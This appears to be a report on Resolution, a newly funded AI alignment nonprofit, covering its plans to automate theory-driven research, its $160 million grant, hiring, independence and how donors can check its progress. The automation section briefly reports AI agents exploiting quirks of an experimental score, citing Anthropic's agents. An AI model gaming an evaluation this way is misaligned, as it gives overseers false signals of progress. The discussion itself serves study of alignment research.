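Size also helps with security and fundraising. AI companies may refuse to share their best models with a small nonprofit that can't keep them secure. ARC's recent experience supports this argument, since the counterexample to its conjecture came from an OpenAI model that the public couldn't use. Resolution can spread the cost of security over all its projects, while a dozen small groups would each pay for their own.

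The founders acknowledge that small teams have advantages too, including focus, strong opinions and little time lost to coordination. They plan to let a few research directors, each reporting to Irving, hire and set their own agendas with wide freedom. It is hard to say whether this will preserve the variety of separate organizations. A donor who dislikes ARC's plan can fund another organization's, but every division of Resolution depends on the same chief and, at first, the same donor.

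### Automating the research

Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automation. AI agents improved quickly at programming from late 2025, so they can now run many experiments, and they have begun to settle open mathematical questions. The founders argue that theory makes automation more useful because it helps researchers reject false progress. An agent judged only by an experimental score may exploit a quirk of the experiment, as Anthropic's agents did. Requiring its ideas to fit a theory as well adds a second, different test.

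They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but concede that their proofs will be about simplified models, so even after a proof is formally checked, another experiment could still reduce doubt. Much of the early work will be mundane, such as writing instructions for coding agents and having one company's model check the work of another's.

The main worry of Resolution's founders is research taste. AI agents can prove a clearly stated theorem, but somebody has to choose which theorem is worth proving, and the founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They believe machines will eventually learn to make these choices but can't yet match the best human researchers. Resolution therefore wants to hire people with good taste, give them many chances to exercise it, and collect data that could help models improve.

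The founders are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems aren't trying to deceive anyone. Language models make mistakes, and mistakes of judgement can be very hard to catch. The founders cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, and plan to study how automation might fail while trying to make it succeed. The history of ARC's conjecture fits their worry fairly well, because a machine settled the formal question but not what "mechanistic" should mean.

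Automated alignment research could also speed up the development of more dangerous AI. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, the researchers joining Resolution guess that it will make good use of existing abilities and avoid work that improves AI systems in general. But they don't want their joining to be taken as an endorsement of everything else it does, and they expect to disagree with some of its priorities.

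### Independence and the supply of researchers

The founders could have joined an AI company, which would have given them models, computing power and a view of how real training works. They stayed outside because they want to be free to warn people loudly if they find only obstacles. They also think safety research in the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that urgent work on current models would pull them in the same direction.

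Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, described Resolution's research bets as under-resourced in *Import AI 461*. Anthropic is one of the companies Resolution wants to stay independent of. That independence will have limits, because an organization that depends on automation needs the companies' best models and may hesitate to criticize whoever supplies them.

Resolution may also hurt smaller theory groups. Its founders recognize that the field is short of experienced researchers who could start organizations, and that they may be recruiting the same people. They don't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, so they could take mentors from other groups without training replacements. They call this effect unwelcome and ask for ideas about how to create posts for younger researchers.

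As remedies, Resolution intends to publish openly and quickly unless a result could be misused, share its automation tools where security allows, encourage donors to support smaller groups, and perhaps give those groups some of its own money. But a small grant wouldn't replace a senior researcher who had left, and a group of five that lost the only person able to judge its mathematics might not get much further with the money.

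### Money, staff and results since the launch

Simplify, a job site, dates the announcement of a $160 million grant to Resolution to 9 July 2026, less than a month after the organization's launch. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million as the base and the other $52 million as conditional on hiring and the need for computing. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, was the only funder at the start and confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

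The full grant is more than four times the £27 million the Alignment Project had for 60 projects, and about 580 times what ARC paid out in the ELK contest. The base includes a small budget for passing money on to other alignment researchers and to the field's shared services.

Resolution pays well above what universities and nonprofits usually do. Effective Altruism's job board lists a senior research engineer's salary as $451,000 a year in person and $270,000 remotely. If 60 people cost an average of $450,000 a year each (an assumed figure), salaries would use up the $108 million in four years, before any spending on computing. High pay helps Resolution compete with AI companies but makes it harder for a small nonprofit to keep its staff.

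Resolution had merged with Timaeus, found an office and hired almost 30 people by early August, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. It has since added the agent foundations team, which works in a field that MIRI had largely left. Timaeus, one of the small theory groups, no longer exists separately, though its leaders chose the merger and helped to found Resolution.

The combined organization does not appear to have made any major research result public yet, which is not surprising because it has existed for only a few months and spent most of them hiring. The speed of the hiring does not indicate whether the research will succeed.

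### What donors can inspect

A prize-giver can read a finished result before paying for it. ARC, for example, paid nothing for most of the ELK proposals it read. But Coefficient Giving had to decide whether to fund Resolution before Resolution had produced any work, so it could judge only the plan and the founders' work elsewhere.

A donor to a nonprofit can then learn much more than a prize-giver can. The donor can ask for a list of abandoned ideas, talk to staff who have left, and find out why the organization changed its goal. A prize-giver may never hear from the people who tried and gave up, as with the matrix bounty.

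Papers are the easiest part of a nonprofit's work to inspect, but they don't show whether its overall plan is progressing. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published its first empirical paper, Wu and Hilton's work on rare outputs, in 2024, and its later estimators come with code that anyone can run. When Winer wrote his account, the most recent public descriptions of ARC's plan left out much of what its researchers by then considered central, so a donor who relied on them would have been about a year behind.

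Negative results are more useful for deciding whether to continue, but an organization has less reason to announce them. ARC did announce the counterexample to its conjecture on cumulative squared error. According to Astral Codex Ten, Resolution wants its chief operating officer to help sustain "a culture of celebrating negative research results". This goal would be more credible if some of Resolution's funding depended on meeting it. The published conditions on the $52 million concern hiring and computing, so as far as the announcement shows, Resolution can get more money by growing quickly but not by finding a fatal flaw in a theory.

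### When a salaried group judges its own agenda

People whose salaries depend on a research agenda have a reason to keep believing in it, even if they are honest. Someone who has worked on an idea for five years will find it easier to imagine how it could succeed, and the colleagues who lost faith in it have probably left. If the idea fails a test, the group can also change its goal and report that it has learned a lot.

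MIRI is the best counterexample, since it largely gave up the work it was known for. It avoided closing because it found another purpose that its supporters would fund. ARC has dropped ideas too, and its list of blog posts shows that it told readers about a former researcher's critical series of posts.

Former researcher David Matolcsi argued in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that a program looking for explanations would have limited computing power, so it would have to decide how much to use on each part of a model's behaviour. He considered this allocation essential for explaining anything interesting, and extremely hard. A later reply, apparently from ARC, stated that ARC had lacked a clear view in 2025, but that its plan had since become much more concrete and no longer seemed to need anything like this allocation.

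To an outsider, this exchange could mean that the researchers found a better plan, as they should, or that the difficulty has moved to a part of the new plan that nobody has criticized yet. Winer's table gives some support to the second reading, because ARC still has no non-trivial example of finding structure in a trained network and using it.

Very few people could settle the question. A probabilist can check whether a theorem about random networks is correct, but judging whether it brings anyone closer to a safe AI system takes years of experience in the field. Most people with that experience work for one of these organizations, compete with one, or have friends at one. Resolution could make this worse by hiring the remaining independent experts, since they could then hardly review its work impartially.

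Defenders of these groups can fairly reply that the same people would judge a prize, as Soares did for the AI Alignment Awards. A contest scored by computation doesn't need expert judges, but it can reward methods that teach the sponsor little, as happened in the White-Box Estimation Challenge.

A nonprofit can still use a contest to test its own agenda. In Phase 1 of that challenge, outsiders with no stake in ARC's agenda showed that its formulas were weak on deep networks, probably more convincingly than ARC would have done alone. Changing the networks afterwards was reasonable for a sponsor that wanted better formulas, but it made Phase 2 a weaker test of whether formulas are the right approach. A donor could pay for a similar contest and have someone outside the organization choose the networks.

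Donors could also ask for predictions. Christiano has already predicted that a failure of ARC's approach may well show within six to twelve months. ARC could specify which results would count as a failure, and an outside reviewer could check at the end of 2027 whether they had occurred. Resolution could do the same for each of its research areas. Coefficient Giving could promise to keep funding a team for another year if it shows convincingly that its own approach can't work, so that it can look for a better one.
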